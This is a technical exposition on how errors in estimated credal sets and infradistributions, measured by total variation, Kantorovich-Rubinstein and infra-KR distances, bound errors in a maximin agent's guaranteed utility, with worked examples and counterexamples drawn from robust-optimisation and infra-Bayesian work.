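Other sets contain every distribution with given *moments*, which are the expected values of chosen functions such as the outcome or its square. The Hausdorff distance in total variation between closed sets of this kind is not always bounded by a constant times the error in the moments, although Sun and Xu state that it is. Suppose the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the true expected squared outcome is 0. The true set then contains only the point mass at 0. If the agent estimates the expected square as a small m > 0, its set contains the point mass at √m, whose total variation distance from the true set is 1 however small m is.

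The bound does hold when the true moments lie in the interior of the range of possible moments. Suppose the true mean is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.51. If the agent mixes any distribution with mean 0.51 with the point mass at 0, giving the point mass weight 1/51, the result has mean 0.5 and is within 1/51 of the original distribution in total variation. This construction fails at the edge of the range because no distribution has moments beyond the edge.

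Under KR distance, the sets in the counterexample do converge, but slowly. For a utility of minus the outcome, the guarantee is 0 under the true set and −√m under the estimate, so an error of 0.0001 in the expected square changes the guarantee by 0.01. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2015), in *Quantitative Stability Analysis for Distributionally Robust Optimization With Moment Constraints*, prove that under their conditions the optimal value is locally Hölder continuous, meaning that its change is at most a constant times some power of the change in the parameters. In the example, the power is 1/2. If an agent describes its set by moments, its guarantee can therefore be Lipschitz in the set but not in the moments it estimates.

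### When only one direction is small

The computed guarantee remains nearly valid if just the directed distance from the true set to the estimated set is small. Suppose that D(K → K') is at most δ. For every P in K, some Q in K' is then within δ of P, so

E_P(u) ≥ E_Q(u) − Lδ ≥ E_K'(u) − Lδ.

The agent can rely on its computed guarantee minus Lδ, however many extra distributions K' contains. This argument doesn't require convexity or the minimax theorem.

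The same total variation argument applies to the credal classifiers of Caprio and colleagues, which list candidate labels with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. If the guaranteed probability is 0.9 and every distribution in the true set is within 0.03 of the classifier's set, the list contains the right label with probability at least 0.87 under each of those distributions.

*Complete Quasi-Metrics for Hyperspaces, Continuous Valuations, and Previsions* (2017) applies a one-way version of KR distance directly to previsions. The distance from F to F' is zero exactly when F is nowhere greater than F'. If F gives the computed guarantees and F' the true ones, a distance of zero means the agent never overstates a guarantee.

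One can also build the estimated set so that it probably contains the true one. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) does this for mixtures of fixed distributions with unknown weights. The true set contains all mixtures whose weights each differ from the true weights by at most some tolerance. The estimated set is defined in the same way, but with estimated weights in place of the true ones and a larger tolerance. Ma and colleagues choose the smallest tolerance for which the estimated set contains the whole true set with a required posterior probability. Whenever the true set is contained, D(K → K') is 0 and the agent can rely on its computed guarantee without subtracting anything.

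An estimate that is far too large also makes D(K → K') equal to 0. If K' contains every success probability from 0 to 1, A's computed guarantee is 0, which is valid but useless, so the agent chooses B. The other directed distance, D(K' → K), limits how much the agent can lose through such caution.

### The maximin value and the cost of acting on an estimate

If all policies share the same credal set and their utilities have Lipschitz constants of at most L, the error in every policy's guarantee is at most ε = L · H(K, K'). If each policy has its own credal set, as the arms in Kosoy's bandits do, ε is L times the largest Hausdorff distance between any policy's original and changed sets.

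The maximin value is then also off by at most ε. The policy with the highest true guarantee, V, has a computed guarantee of at least V − ε, so the computed maximin value V' is at least V − ε. By the same argument with the two sets exchanged, V is at least V' − ε.

If each policy has its own Lipschitz constant but no single L covers them all, the maximin value can stay wrong even as the estimated set approaches the true one. Let the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and let policy n yield the smaller of 1 and n times the outcome, so its Lipschitz constant is n. The true set contains only the point mass at 0, and the estimate contains only the point mass at 1/k. As k grows, the computed guarantee of any fixed policy goes to 0, which is its true guarantee. But policy k has a computed guarantee of 1, so the computed maximin value is 1 for every k, while the true value is 0.

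Now let π be the best policy under K and π' the best under K'. An agent that follows π' loses at most 2ε in guaranteed utility, because

E_K(u_π') ≥ E_K'(u_π') − ε ≥ E_K'(u_π) − ε ≥ E_K(u_π) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π' is at least as good as π under the estimated set. The bound therefore has two error terms, one for overrating the policy the agent chooses and one for underrating the policy it should have chosen.

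Both mistakes can happen together, so the factor of two can't be improved. Suppose A's probability of success truly ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, but the estimated range is 0.65 to 0.85, a distance of 0.05. The alternative is now a bet that pays 0.49 if A succeeds and 1.49 if A fails. The bet does worst at the upper end of the range, so its true guarantee is 0.69. The agent computes guarantees of 0.64 for the bet and 0.65 for A, so it chooses A, whose true guarantee is 0.6. The loss is 0.09, compared with a bound of 0.10. Raising both payoffs of the bet by just under 0.01 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.10.

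The two directed distances give a finer bound. The first step in the chain of inequalities involves only overstatement and the last only understatement, so the loss is at most

L · [D(K → K') + D(K' → K)].

If the estimated set contains the true one, the first term is zero and the factor of two disappears. For the same Hausdorff distance, the worst-case loss of an agent that errs only on the side of caution is therefore half that of an agent that may err in both directions.

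### Jumps in the chosen policy

Suppose B again yields 0.58 for certain, and the agent estimates A's range as 0.55 to 0.75 instead of 0.6 to 0.8. As with the earlier estimate of 0.55 to 0.8, the agent switches to B and loses 0.02 in guaranteed utility. The Hausdorff distance is 0.05, so the loss is well within the bound of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The computed maximin value is also off by 0.02.

If the estimated lower end falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the computed maximin value falls gradually to 0.58 and then stays there. But the chosen action jumps from A to B as the lower end passes 0.58. The two actions have the same computed guarantee at that point, so the computed value doesn't jump.

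The bound on the loss applies only to guaranteed utility. If A really succeeds with probability 0.8, switching lowers the agent's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.58. An arbitrarily small change in the estimate can therefore reduce expected utility by 0.22, even though it reduces guaranteed utility by at most 0.02.

The jump can't happen if the best policy's guarantee exceeds every other policy's by more than 2ε, because the agent then picks the best policy despite its errors. In the example the margin is 0.02, so any estimate with ε below 0.01 is good enough. Because B's utility is certain, the lower end only needs to stay above 0.58. Caprio and colleagues similarly give conditions under which small changes in the predicted class probabilities don't change whether a classifier answers or abstains.

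Letting the agent randomise between A and B doesn't remove the jump. If it plays A with probability x, its guarantee is x times A's lower end plus (1 − x) times 0.58. The guarantee is linear in x, so the best x is 1 when A's lower end is above 0.58 and 0 when it is below. At exactly 0.58, every x is equally good.

The best policy changes smoothly when the guarantee has a curved peak. Suppose the agent chooses a stake x between 0 and 1 and receives x − x²/2 if A succeeds and −x²/2 if A fails. When A's lowest probability of success is p, the guarantee is px − x²/2, and the best stake is p. If p is 0.6 but the agent estimates it as 0.55, the agent stakes 0.05 too little and loses 0.00125 in guaranteed utility.

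### What robust optimization needs for stable solutions

Sun and Xu prove that optimal values converge when the estimated sets converge to the true set in their pseudometric. They assume that the decisions form a compact set, that the sets of distributions are convex and weakly compact, and that the loss is Lipschitz in the decision. Under the same assumptions, every limit of estimated optimal decisions is optimal for the true set, but some truly optimal decisions may never appear as limits. If B yielded exactly 0.6 and the estimated lower ends approached 0.6 from below, the agent would choose B every time, although A is just as good under the true set. The set of optimal policies can therefore suddenly grow in the limit, but this does not harm the guarantee.

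How far a decision can move depends on how quickly the guarantee falls away from its peak. Suppose that a policy at distance s from the nearest optimal policy has a guarantee at least τs² below the maximin value, for some τ > 0. This is a *second-order growth condition*. The agent's chosen policy has a guarantee at most 2ε below the maximin value, so τs² is at most 2ε, and the policy lies within √(2ε/τ) of an optimal one. For the stakes above, τ is 1/2 and ε is 0.05, so the bound is about 0.45, far more than the actual distance of 0.05. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of ε, halving it requires an estimate four times as accurate.

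*On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* gives a result of this form for an ambiguity set of mixtures that put weight 1 − θ on the observed distribution of the data and weight θ on any member of a larger set. When θ changes, the optimal value changes by at most a constant times the change in θ. Under second-order growth, the optimal decisions move by at most a constant times the square root of that change. The growth condition holds, for instance, when the loss is strongly convex in the decision, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Zhang and colleagues also need second-order growth to bound how far optimal solutions move, but they impose it on the Lagrange dual of the problem of finding the worst distribution.

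The worst distribution can jump too. If a bet pays slightly more when A succeeds than when it fails, the worst success probability in A's true range is 0.6. If the bet pays slightly more for failure instead, the worst probability is 0.8. A single maximin agent can ignore this jump because its guarantee hardly changes. Ma and colleagues study equilibrium problems in which the worst distribution also enters the conditions that a solution has to satisfy. They subtract a small multiple of the squared length of the weight vector from the quantity that the worst distribution maximises, which makes the choice unique when several distributions are equally bad. They prove that the resulting solutions converge to a solution of the true problem as the data grow and the multiple shrinks to zero.

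Wang (2026) writes in *Statistical Consistency of Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization* that the convergence of optimal values is well understood, but that a unified analysis of solution sets and feasible regions is largely missing, especially for problems with constraints. With constraints, even the optimal value can jump when the set changes slightly. Suppose an agent earns 1 from action A and nothing from action B, but may only choose an action with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.6. B always succeeds, and the true range for A's success probability is 0.6 to 0.8, so A is allowed and the optimal value is 1. If the agent estimates the lower end as 0.599, it has to rule out A, and the optimal value drops to 0.

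## How is the distance extended from sets of distributions to infradistributions?

An agent that starts with a credal set may need more than a credal set after making an observation. If it just conditions every distribution on the observation, its maximin choice can contradict the plan that had the best guarantee beforehand. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by using infradistributions, and Appel and Kosoy have extended the KR distance to them. A small distance still bounds the error in a guarantee, but two infradistributions can be far apart even when every utility between 0 and 1 has the same guarantee under both.

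### Why updating needs an extra number

A lamp is about to turn green or red, with probability 1/2 each. The agent's credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and all their mixtures. If the lamp turns red, the agent receives 0 under P and 1 under Q. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 under P and 0 under Q.

Before the lamp lights up, the plan to bet has an expected utility of 0.5 under both P, where all of it comes from green, and Q, where all of it comes from red, so its guarantee is 0.5. The plan to take the sure 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.2 under P and 0.7 under Q, so its guarantee is only 0.2. The agent therefore plans to bet.

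Then the lamp turns green. If the agent conditions P and Q on this, the bet pays 1 under P and 0 under Q, so its guarantee is 0 and the agent takes the sure 0.4. The agent has dropped its plan although nothing unforeseen happened. Losing the bet under Q was acceptable because red would have paid 1 under Q, but conditioning discards this information.

The agent can keep the information by storing it as a number. An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on the outcomes and b is a nonnegative number. The total mass of m need not be 1. The value of a function f under (m, b) is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. Aryal and colleagues write m as a scale factor λ times a probability distribution μ, so the value is λ·E_μ(f) + b. They describe b as a record of the value from branches that an observation has ruled out.

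After green, P becomes an a-measure with scale 1/2 and b = 0, and Q becomes one with scale 1/2 and b = 1/2. The bet is worth 0.5 under both, while the sure 0.4 is worth 0.2 under the first and 0.7 under the second. These are the same numbers as before the observation, so the agent still bets. (The full update rule also rescales the set. Here it doubles both a-measures, so that the scales become 1 and the values of b become 0 and 1.)

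### Infradistributions as sets and as functionals

In set form, an *infradistribution* is a set J of a-measures that meets five conditions. It is convex and closed, like a credal set. It is also upper-complete, so if (m, b) is in J, then so is every pair with the same m and a larger b. Adding such pairs never changes a worst case. The measures that occur in J must all lie in a compact set. With finitely many outcomes, this only means that their total mass is bounded. J is also normalised, which means that the constant utilities 0 and 1 have worst-case values of 0 and 1 respectively.

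In functional form, an infradistribution is the function h that gives each bounded continuous f its worst-case value:

h(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in J }

This functional is concave and never decreases when f increases. Its Lipschitz constant is finite and equals the greatest total mass of any measure in J. It also satisfies a compactness condition, which requires that for any ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that changing f only outside that set changes h(f) by at most ε times the size of the change. Appel and Kosoy prove that every normalised functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, the set of all a-measures with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Each a-measure in the set defines a hyperplane that lies on or above the graph of h, and h is the lower envelope of these hyperplanes.

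A *minimal point* of J is an a-measure whose b can't be lowered without the a-measure leaving J. Only minimal points affect the worst case. If they are all probability distributions with b = 0, the infradistribution is *crisp*. It then amounts to a credal set, and h is the lower expectation. Aryal and colleagues, who implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems, store each infradistribution as a finite list of minimal points. They leave out any minimal point that is a mixture of others, because it never lowers the worst case.

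For a crisp infradistribution, doubling a utility doubles its guarantee. This fails in general. After green, let s be the outcome in which the bet wins and t the outcome in which it loses. The rescaled infradistribution is

h(f) = min { f(s), f(t) + 1 }.

The original bet has f(s) = 1 and f(t) = 0, so its value is 1. Raising the payoff at s to 2 leaves the value at 1, because the payoff after red is unchanged. The value of a large utility therefore doesn't follow from the values of smaller ones, so a distance between infradistributions has to take large utilities into account.

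### The infra-KR metric

Appel and Kosoy define the *infra-KR metric* as

d(h, h') = sup_f |h(f) − h'(f)| / max { 1, Lip(f), ‖f‖ },

where f ranges over all bounded Lipschitz functions, Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. This is a metric. The triangle inequality holds for each f separately, so it also holds for the supremum. If the distance is zero, h and h' agree on every bounded Lipschitz function, and the compactness condition extends this agreement to all bounded continuous functions.

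For two single distributions, the metric reduces to the KR distance. If c is the denominator for a function f, then f/c has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and takes values between −1 and 1, so it is one of the test functions in the infra-Bayesian KR distance. Expectations scale with the function, so dividing the gap for f by c gives the gap for f/c. Allowing larger functions therefore does not increase the supremum, which equals the KR distance.

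The three terms in the denominator correspond to three ways of changing an a-measure. Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between two a-measures by the largest difference in the values that they give to a test function. This equals

KR(m, m') + |b − b'|,

where KR(m, m') is the largest difference between m(f) and m'(f) for a test function f. Within a distance of r, one can move an amount r/d(x, y) of mass from outcome x to outcome y, add or remove an amount r of mass at some outcome, or change b by r. The first change alters the value of f by at most r·Lip(f), the second by at most r·‖f‖, and the third by r. Combining the three doesn't allow a larger effect, so the value changes by at most r times the denominator.

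Without the 1 in the denominator, a tiny change in b could produce a large distance. Suppose there is only one possible outcome, so that a utility is just a number x and a measure is just an amount of mass. Let one infradistribution have the a-measures (1, 0) and (2, 0), and let the other have (1, 0) and (2, ε), where ε is small:

h(x) = min { x, 2x } and h'(x) = min { x, 2x + ε }.

At x = −ε, the values are −2ε and −ε. Dividing their difference by |x| alone would give a distance of 1, however small ε was. With the 1 included in the divisor, the distance is ε, which is how far the second a-measure has moved.

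Appel and Kosoy also name an analogue of total variation, the supremum of |h(f) − h'(f)| / ‖f‖ over bounded continuous functions f. For single distributions, this is twice the total variation distance, because f can range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The denominator has no 1 in it, so this analogue does put the two infradistributions above at a distance of 1.

They prefer the KR version for learning agents, whose outcomes are usually whole histories of actions and observations. If two models of the world make the same predictions for a million steps and then diverge completely, their total variation distance can be 1. But their KR distance is small if the metric on histories gives little weight to late steps, as a utility function with time discounting does. A model can then be good enough without matching the world forever.

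### From close guarantees to close sets, and back

The Hausdorff distance applies to infradistributions as well, with the distance between a-measures in place of the distance between distributions. For two infradistributions with sets J and J', Appel and Kosoy prove that

H(J, J') ≤ d(h, h') ≤ 2 · H(J, J').

The upper bound implies that close sets give close guarantees. Let (m, b) be the worst a-measure in J for some function f, and let c be the denominator for f. Some (m', b') in J' is within δ = H(J, J') of (m, b). Appel and Kosoy compare the two a-measures at two test functions, f/c and the constant 0, and extrapolate linearly to f. They allow an error of δ at each point, which gives the factor of 2.

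This counts the error in b twice. KR(m, m') and |b − b'| together are at most δ, and c is at least 1, so

h'(f) ≤ m'(f) + b' ≤ m(f) + b + c·KR(m, m') + |b − b'| ≤ h(f) + cδ.

The same bound holds with the two infradistributions exchanged, so the infra-KR distance is at most the Hausdorff distance. The lower bound gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal.

The lower bound means that if the guarantees are close, the sets are close. It is harder to prove because it requires finding an a-measure in J' near each a-measure in J. Let (m, b) be an a-measure in J with hyperplane ψ(f) = m(f) + b, and let d be the infra-KR distance. The proof needs a hyperplane ψ' that lies on or above the graph of h', so that it belongs to J', and that stays within d of ψ on all test functions.

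Appel and Kosoy turn these requirements into two regions that ψ' must separate. The lower region is the convex hull of all points below the graph of h' together with all points that lie over test functions and more than d below ψ. The upper region contains all points that lie over test functions and at least d above ψ. Both regions are convex and the lower one is open, so if they don't overlap, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a hyperplane between them, which gives the required ψ'.

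Suppose the regions did overlap. A common point would lie over a test function f = p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂. Here f₁ is a test function whose point lies more than d below ψ, and f₂ is any function whose point lies below the graph of h'. The weight p is less than 1, since a point can't be both more than d below ψ and at least d above it. The common point is at least d above ψ, and ψ is affine, so comparing heights gives

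(1 − p) · (h'(f₂) − ψ(f₂)) > (1 + p) · d.

ψ is never below h, so the gap h'(f₂) − h(f₂) is more than d·(1 + p)/(1 − p). But (1 − p)·f₂ = f − p·f₁, and both f and f₁ are test functions, so the Lipschitz constant and the largest absolute value of f₂ are at most (1 + p)/(1 − p). By the definition of d, the gap is then at most d·(1 + p)/(1 − p), which is a contradiction.

*Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* (2025) proves a duality theorem for convex sets of distributions with related geometry. It describes a ball of radius ε in KR distance as the convex hull of simple transfers, each of which moves mass ε/d(x, y) from x to y. A function that separates a convex set from such a ball can only change by a limited amount under each transfer, so its rate of change between any two outcomes is limited. Lipschitz functions are therefore enough to detect the distance.

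### The bound on a guarantee

For a utility u with Lipschitz constant L and values between −M and M, the definition of the metric immediately gives

|h(u) − h'(u)| ≤ max { 1, L, M } · d(h, h').

In the lamp example, suppose red actually pays 0.9 under Q instead of 1. Then b for the second a-measure is 0.9 after rescaling, and the infra-KR distance from the agent's infradistribution to the true one is 0.1. If s and t are 1 apart, the bet has L = M = 1, so its guarantee can be off by at most 0.1. The error is exactly 0.1, since the agent computes 1 and the true value is 0.9.

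The one-sided bound for credal sets also holds for infradistributions, since h'(f) ≤ h(f) + cδ whenever the directed distance from the true set J to the estimate J' is at most δ. The bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy also stays the same, because it depends only on the errors in the guarantees.

Under a credal set, scaling a utility down scales its error down by the same factor, but under a general infradistribution the error bound never falls below the infra-KR distance, because an error in b doesn't shrink with the utility. In the one-outcome example with (2, 0) and (2, ε), a utility of −ε has an error of ε, as large as the utility. An agent whose remaining choices involve only small stakes therefore needs an estimate whose error is small relative to those stakes.

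### Credal sets as a special case

Let K and K' be the credal sets of two crisp infradistributions. Lower expectations scale with the function, so the infra-KR distance is again a supremum over test functions alone:

d(h, h') = sup { |E_K(f) − E_K'(f)| : Lip(f) ≤ 1, ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }

The nearest point to (P, 0) among the pairs (Q, b) has b = 0, so the Hausdorff distance between J and J' equals that between K and K'. The equality of the two distances is then the duality theorem of Li and Lin, restricted to functions with values between −1 and 1.

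This restriction has no effect if no two outcomes are more than 2 apart. Any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 then varies by at most 2, and adding a constant brings it into the required range. The constant shifts both lower expectations equally, so their difference stays the same. If some outcomes are more than 2 apart, the infra-KR distance equals Li and Lin's distance computed with all distances between outcomes capped at 2.

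For general infradistributions, adding a constant to a utility can change the difference between two guarantees, so the denominator must include ‖f‖ even when outcomes are close together. With a single outcome, for example, every function has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and there is only one credal set, but there are infinitely many infradistributions.

### Which sequences converge

Appel and Kosoy prove that the space of infradistributions is complete under the infra-KR metric. If an agent keeps refining its estimate and the estimates get arbitrarily close to one another, they converge to an infradistribution. The proof uses the fact that closed sets of a-measures that get arbitrarily close to one another in Hausdorff distance have a closed limit. Appel and Kosoy then check that this limit meets the other conditions for an infradistribution.

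The distance between two infradistributions depends on the metric used for outcomes. But if the same sequences of outcomes converge under two complete metrics, then the same sequences of infradistributions converge under the distances built from them. Appel and Kosoy also describe the open sets of infradistributions without using any metric on outcomes.

However, the rates can differ. Suppose the outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and we compare the usual distance |x − y| with its square root. The point masses at 0 and 1/n are 1/n apart under the usual distance and 1/√n apart under the square-root distance. A utility of √x has no finite Lipschitz constant under the usual distance, so the bound above doesn't apply. Under the square-root distance its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the bound gives an error of at most 1/√n, which is the actual error. An agent can therefore choose the metric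 that suits its utility function, as long as it also measures the error in its estimate with that metric.

If h_n converges to h in the infra-KR metric, then the guarantee h_n(f) converges to h(f) for every bounded continuous utility f, even if f is not Lipschitz. Appel and Kosoy first prove this for uniformly continuous f by bounding f above and below by Lipschitz functions. For other bounded continuous f, they find a compact set of outcomes that nearly determines the values of all the h_n, and they replace f outside that set with a better-behaved function. The argument gives no rate of convergence.

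For crisp infradistributions, the converse also holds, by Li and Lin's convergence result for credal sets. Their condition on remote outcomes holds automatically when distances between outcomes are capped at 2.

### Far apart with the same guarantees

For general infradistributions, the converse fails, and a single outcome is enough to show it. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let

h_n(x) = min { x, 2x + n } and h(x) = x.

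Both h and h_n are infradistributions. The minimal points of h_n are the mixtures of (1, 0) and (2, n), while the only minimal point of h is (1, 0). The two functionals agree whenever x ≥ −n, so h_n(x) equals h(x) for any fixed x once n is large enough. They agree on every utility between 0 and 1 for all n.

Yet the infra-KR distance between h_n and h is 1 for every n. If x is below −n, the values differ by |x| − n. Dividing by |x| gives 1 − n/|x|, which approaches 1 as x goes to minus infinity. As n grows, the disagreement moves to more negative utilities but doesn't get smaller relative to them. Comparing the sets gives the same distance. Every measure in the set of h has mass 1, so the nearest a-measure to (2, n) is (1, n), at a distance of 1.

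Appel and Kosoy give three conditions for compactness. Every sequence from a collection of infradistributions has a convergent subsequence exactly when the collection meets all three. First, the measures' total masses must have a common bound. Second, for every ε > 0, one compact set of outcomes must contain all but ε of the mass of every measure. Third, for every ε > 0, there must be one cutoff for b such that removing all a-measures whose b exceeds it, and then restoring upper-completeness, moves each infradistribution by at most ε. Appel and Kosoy call this third condition *b-uniformity*.

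The sequence h_n meets the first two conditions but not b-uniformity. When n > β, a cutoff of β leaves only measures with a mass of at most 1 + β/n in the set of h_n. The removed point (2, n) is 1 − β/n away from what remains. This distance approaches 1 as n grows, so every cutoff changes some members of the sequence by almost 1.

If a sequence does meet all three conditions, the convergence of h_n(f) for every bounded continuous f is enough for convergence in the metric. Each subsequence then has a further subsequence that converges to some infradistribution, and this limit agrees with h on every f, so it is h. Crisp infradistributions on a compact outcome space always meet the conditions. So do those whose minimal points all have a total mass and a b that add up to 1. (Appel and Kosoy apply the same compactness result to infrakernels, which assign an infradistribution to each state. With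 b-uniformity on compact sets of states, these are the maps that are bounded and continuous in the infra-KR metric.)

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, removing every a-measure with b above 1 repairs the counterexample. The removal changes no guarantee, because such an a-measure gives any of these utilities a value above 1, and the worst-case value is never above 1. The a-measure (1 + 1/n, 1) then replaces (2, n), and the distance from h falls to 1/n.

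But this doesn't work in general. In the original lamp example, the agent has h(f) = min { f(s), f(t) + 1 } after green. If it forgot Q, it would have h'(f) = f(s). For utilities between 0 and 1, f(t) + 1 is at least 1 and f(s) is at most 1, so both functionals give every utility the same guarantee. Red already gave the maximum utility under Q, so Q can no longer produce the worst case. The infra-KR distance between h and h' is still 1. If f(s) = c and f(t) = −c for a large c, h(f) and h'(f) differ by 2c − 1 and the denominator is 2c, so the ratio approaches 1 as c grows. The a-measure responsible for this has b = 1, so the cutoff doesn't remove it.

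Closeness in the infra-KR metric is therefore sufficient for a continuous guarantee but not necessary. For an agent with utilities between 0 and 1, a large distance may come entirely from utilities it will never have. Before rejecting an estimate as too inaccurate, the agent should check how much the guarantee differs for the utilities it might use.

### Why the metric covers all bounded functions

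Appel and Kosoy originally defined infradistributions only for functions with values between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the wider definition adds information that is useless to an agent with utilities in that range. It also makes the normalisation look more arbitrary, since 0 and 1 are no longer the worst and best possible utilities.

The narrower definition removes both problem cases above, but it makes the sets harder to handle. If functions only take values between 0 and 1, one can do more than increase b in an a-measure without lowering any value. In the lamp example, where P and Q are the two distributions after green, the pair (Q − P, 1) gives f the value f(t) − f(s) + 1, which is never negative for such functions. Adding this pair to (P, 0) gives (Q, 1). An upper-complete set that contains (P, 0) therefore also contains (Q, 1), so forgetting Q does not change the set. Similarly,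 (2, n) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, n), so h_n and h have the same set.

To be upper-complete in this sense, a set has to contain signed measures, which may have negative mass at some outcomes, and measures with arbitrarily large mass. With the wider definition, which uses all bounded functions, only b can grow without limit. Nearly all of Appel and Kosoy's proofs about the metric rely on compactness arguments, which they could adapt to an unbounded b but not to the larger sets. The KR distance also no longer matches weak convergence once measures can be negative. They switched to the wider definition after failing for a month to make the narrower one work, and the change also simplified other operations, such as combining several constraints into one infradistribution. One could still treat infradistributions that agree on utilities between 0 and 1 as the same, but they don't know whether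 the resulting space would behave well.

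## For which utility functions does the guarantee jump?

If a utility function is Lipschitz, a small KR distance between the estimated and the true credal set keeps the guarantee nearly right. But many goals involve a threshold. For example, if the goal is to keep a machine below its temperature limit, the utility drops from 1 to 0 between two temperatures that are arbitrarily close together. The guarantee for such a goal can be off by 1 even when the KR distance is arbitrarily small.

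### Which distance suits which utility

In the table, "distance" means the Hausdorff distance H between the estimated and the true set, built on the named distance between single distributions.

| Utility | Distance that has to go to zero | Error in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Values between 0 and M, possibly with jumps | Total variation | At most M · H |
| Lipschitz constant L | KR | At most L · H |
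| Bounded and continuous | Any distance for weak convergence, such as KR with bounded test functions | Goes to zero, with no common rate |
| Continuous, growing at most like the p-th power of distance | p-Wasserstein, or KR plus a condition on remote outcomes | Goes to zero, with no common rate |

(With a suitable metric on histories, discounted utilities over long histories can belong in the second row.)

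Bounded continuous utilities have no common rate of convergence because they can be arbitrarily steep. Li and Yu prove that the Hausdorff distance in total variation equals the largest error in the guarantee over all continuous utilities with values between 0 and 1. A common rate for these utilities would therefore imply convergence in total variation, which fails for the point masses at 1/n. Including utilities with jumps does not increase the largest error in Li and Yu's result, since steep continuous functions can approximate them.

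Even for a single continuous utility, the guarantee can converge very slowly. Let u(0) = 0 and u(x) = 1/(1 − ln x) for x between 0 and 1. If the true distribution is the point mass at 0 and the estimate is the point mass at one millionth, the guarantee is off by about 0.067. To halve this error, the agent would need an estimate within half a trillionth of the truth.

The guarantee can jump when the utility is unbounded, because a remote outcome can change expected utility even if its probability is small. Suppose the true set contains only the point mass at 0, and the estimate puts probability 1/n² on the point n and the rest on 0. The KR distance is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. But for a utility of −x², the computed guarantee is −1 for every n, while the true guarantee is 0.

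The *p-Wasserstein distance* detects this error. It is the p-th root of the smallest possible average of the p-th power of the distance that probability moves, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. For p = 1 it is the KR distance. In the example, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1 for every n. Li and Lin's convergence result for KR distance extends to every p, for continuous utilities that grow at most like the p-th power of distance.

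They also show that KR distance is enough if their condition on remote outcomes holds for the p-th power of distance, jointly for all the later estimated sets. In the example with p = 2, outcomes farther than R from 0 contribute 1 whenever n is above R, so the condition fails.

### Finitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, every utility is bounded and has a Lipschitz constant, so each of these distances keeps every guarantee continuous. Gibbs and Su's bounds for single distributions carry over to credal sets, because they hold for every pair of members:

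d_min · H_TV ≤ H_KR ≤ d_max · H_TV

Here d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances between two different outcomes. For example, if a sensor reports temperatures from 90 to 110 degrees in steps of 0.1, d_min is 0.1 and d_max is 20. A utility with values between 0 and 1 then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/d_min = 10, even if it jumps at a threshold, so its guarantee is off by at most 10 times the KR distance.

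For a sensor that reports in steps of 0.001 degrees, the factor is 1,000. A finite outcome space therefore helps an agent only if the error in its estimate is small compared with the spacing between outcomes.

Not all the distances are related by constant factors in this way. The p-Wasserstein distance lies between d_min times and d_max times the p-th root of the total variation distance, so, like Hellinger distance, it can shrink more slowly than total variation.

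### A threshold at the edge of safety

Let x be the number of degrees by which the machine stays below its limit, so a negative x means overheating. The utility is 1 if the machine is safe and 0 if it isn't, and the guarantee is the lower probability of safety. Suppose first that "safe" means x > 0.

Let the true set contain only the point mass at 0, and let the n-th estimated set contain only the point mass at 1/n. If utility is 0 at 0 and 1 at every 1/n, each estimate gives a guarantee of 1, but the true guarantee is 0. The KR distance between the sets is 1/n, so it shrinks to 0 as the estimate improves, while the error in the guarantee stays at 1. An agent relying on any of these estimates would turn down a sure utility of 0.99 and get 0.

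Optimisation can push an outcome exactly onto a threshold, even if real outcomes rarely fall there otherwise. If the machine produces more when it runs hotter, the agent has a reason to choose the hottest setting that still counts as safe under its estimate.

### Which errors survive in the limit

The direction of the error depends on whether the safe region includes its boundary. Li and Lin consider weakly compact sets K_n whose guarantees converge to those of a weakly compact set K for every bounded continuous utility. They prove that for every open region G,

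lim inf P_n(G) ≥ P(G),

where P_n(G) and P(G) are the lower probabilities of G under K_n and K. The region x > 0 is open, so the agent can't understate its guarantee in the limit. It can still overstate it, as the estimates at 1/n show.

Now suppose that x = 0 also counts as safe. The safe region x ≥ 0 is closed, and the inequality reverses. For a closed region F,

lim sup P_n(F) ≤ P(F).

Let f_k be continuous functions that equal 1 on F and fall to 0 within a distance of 1/k outside it. Each f_k is at least as large as the threshold utility, so P_n(F) is at most the guarantee of f_k under K_n. As n grows, that guarantee converges to the guarantee of f_k under K, which is at most the expected value of f_k under any Q in K. As k grows, this expected value falls to Q(F). The limit of P_n(F) is therefore at most Q(F) for every Q in K, and so at most P(F).

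Therefore, with a closed safe region, the agent can't overstate its guarantee in the limit, but it can understate it. If the estimates are point masses at −1/n and the truth is again the point mass at 0, every computed guarantee is 0 although the true guarantee is 1, so the agent shuts down a safe machine.

The proof for closed regions doesn't require K to be compact, but Li and Lin's result for open regions does. For example, let K consist of all finite mixtures of the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every member of K gives x > 0 probability 1, so the guarantee is 1. The closure of K also contains the point mass at 0, which lowers the guarantee to 0, although the Hausdorff distance between K and its closure is 0.

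An agent with a fixed amount of error can still overstate its guarantee when the safe region includes its boundary. If the truth is the point mass at −0.001 and the estimate is the point mass at 0, the agent overstates its guarantee by 1. The result for closed regions implies only that the overstatement stops once the estimate is close enough to the truth, and the agent doesn't know how close that is.

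The jump disappears if no member of the true set gives the boundary positive probability. The open and closed versions of the safe region then have the same true guarantee, and by the two inequalities the computed guarantees converge to it. If some member does give the boundary positive probability, the error in the limit is at most the boundary's upper probability, which is the highest probability that any member of the true set gives it.

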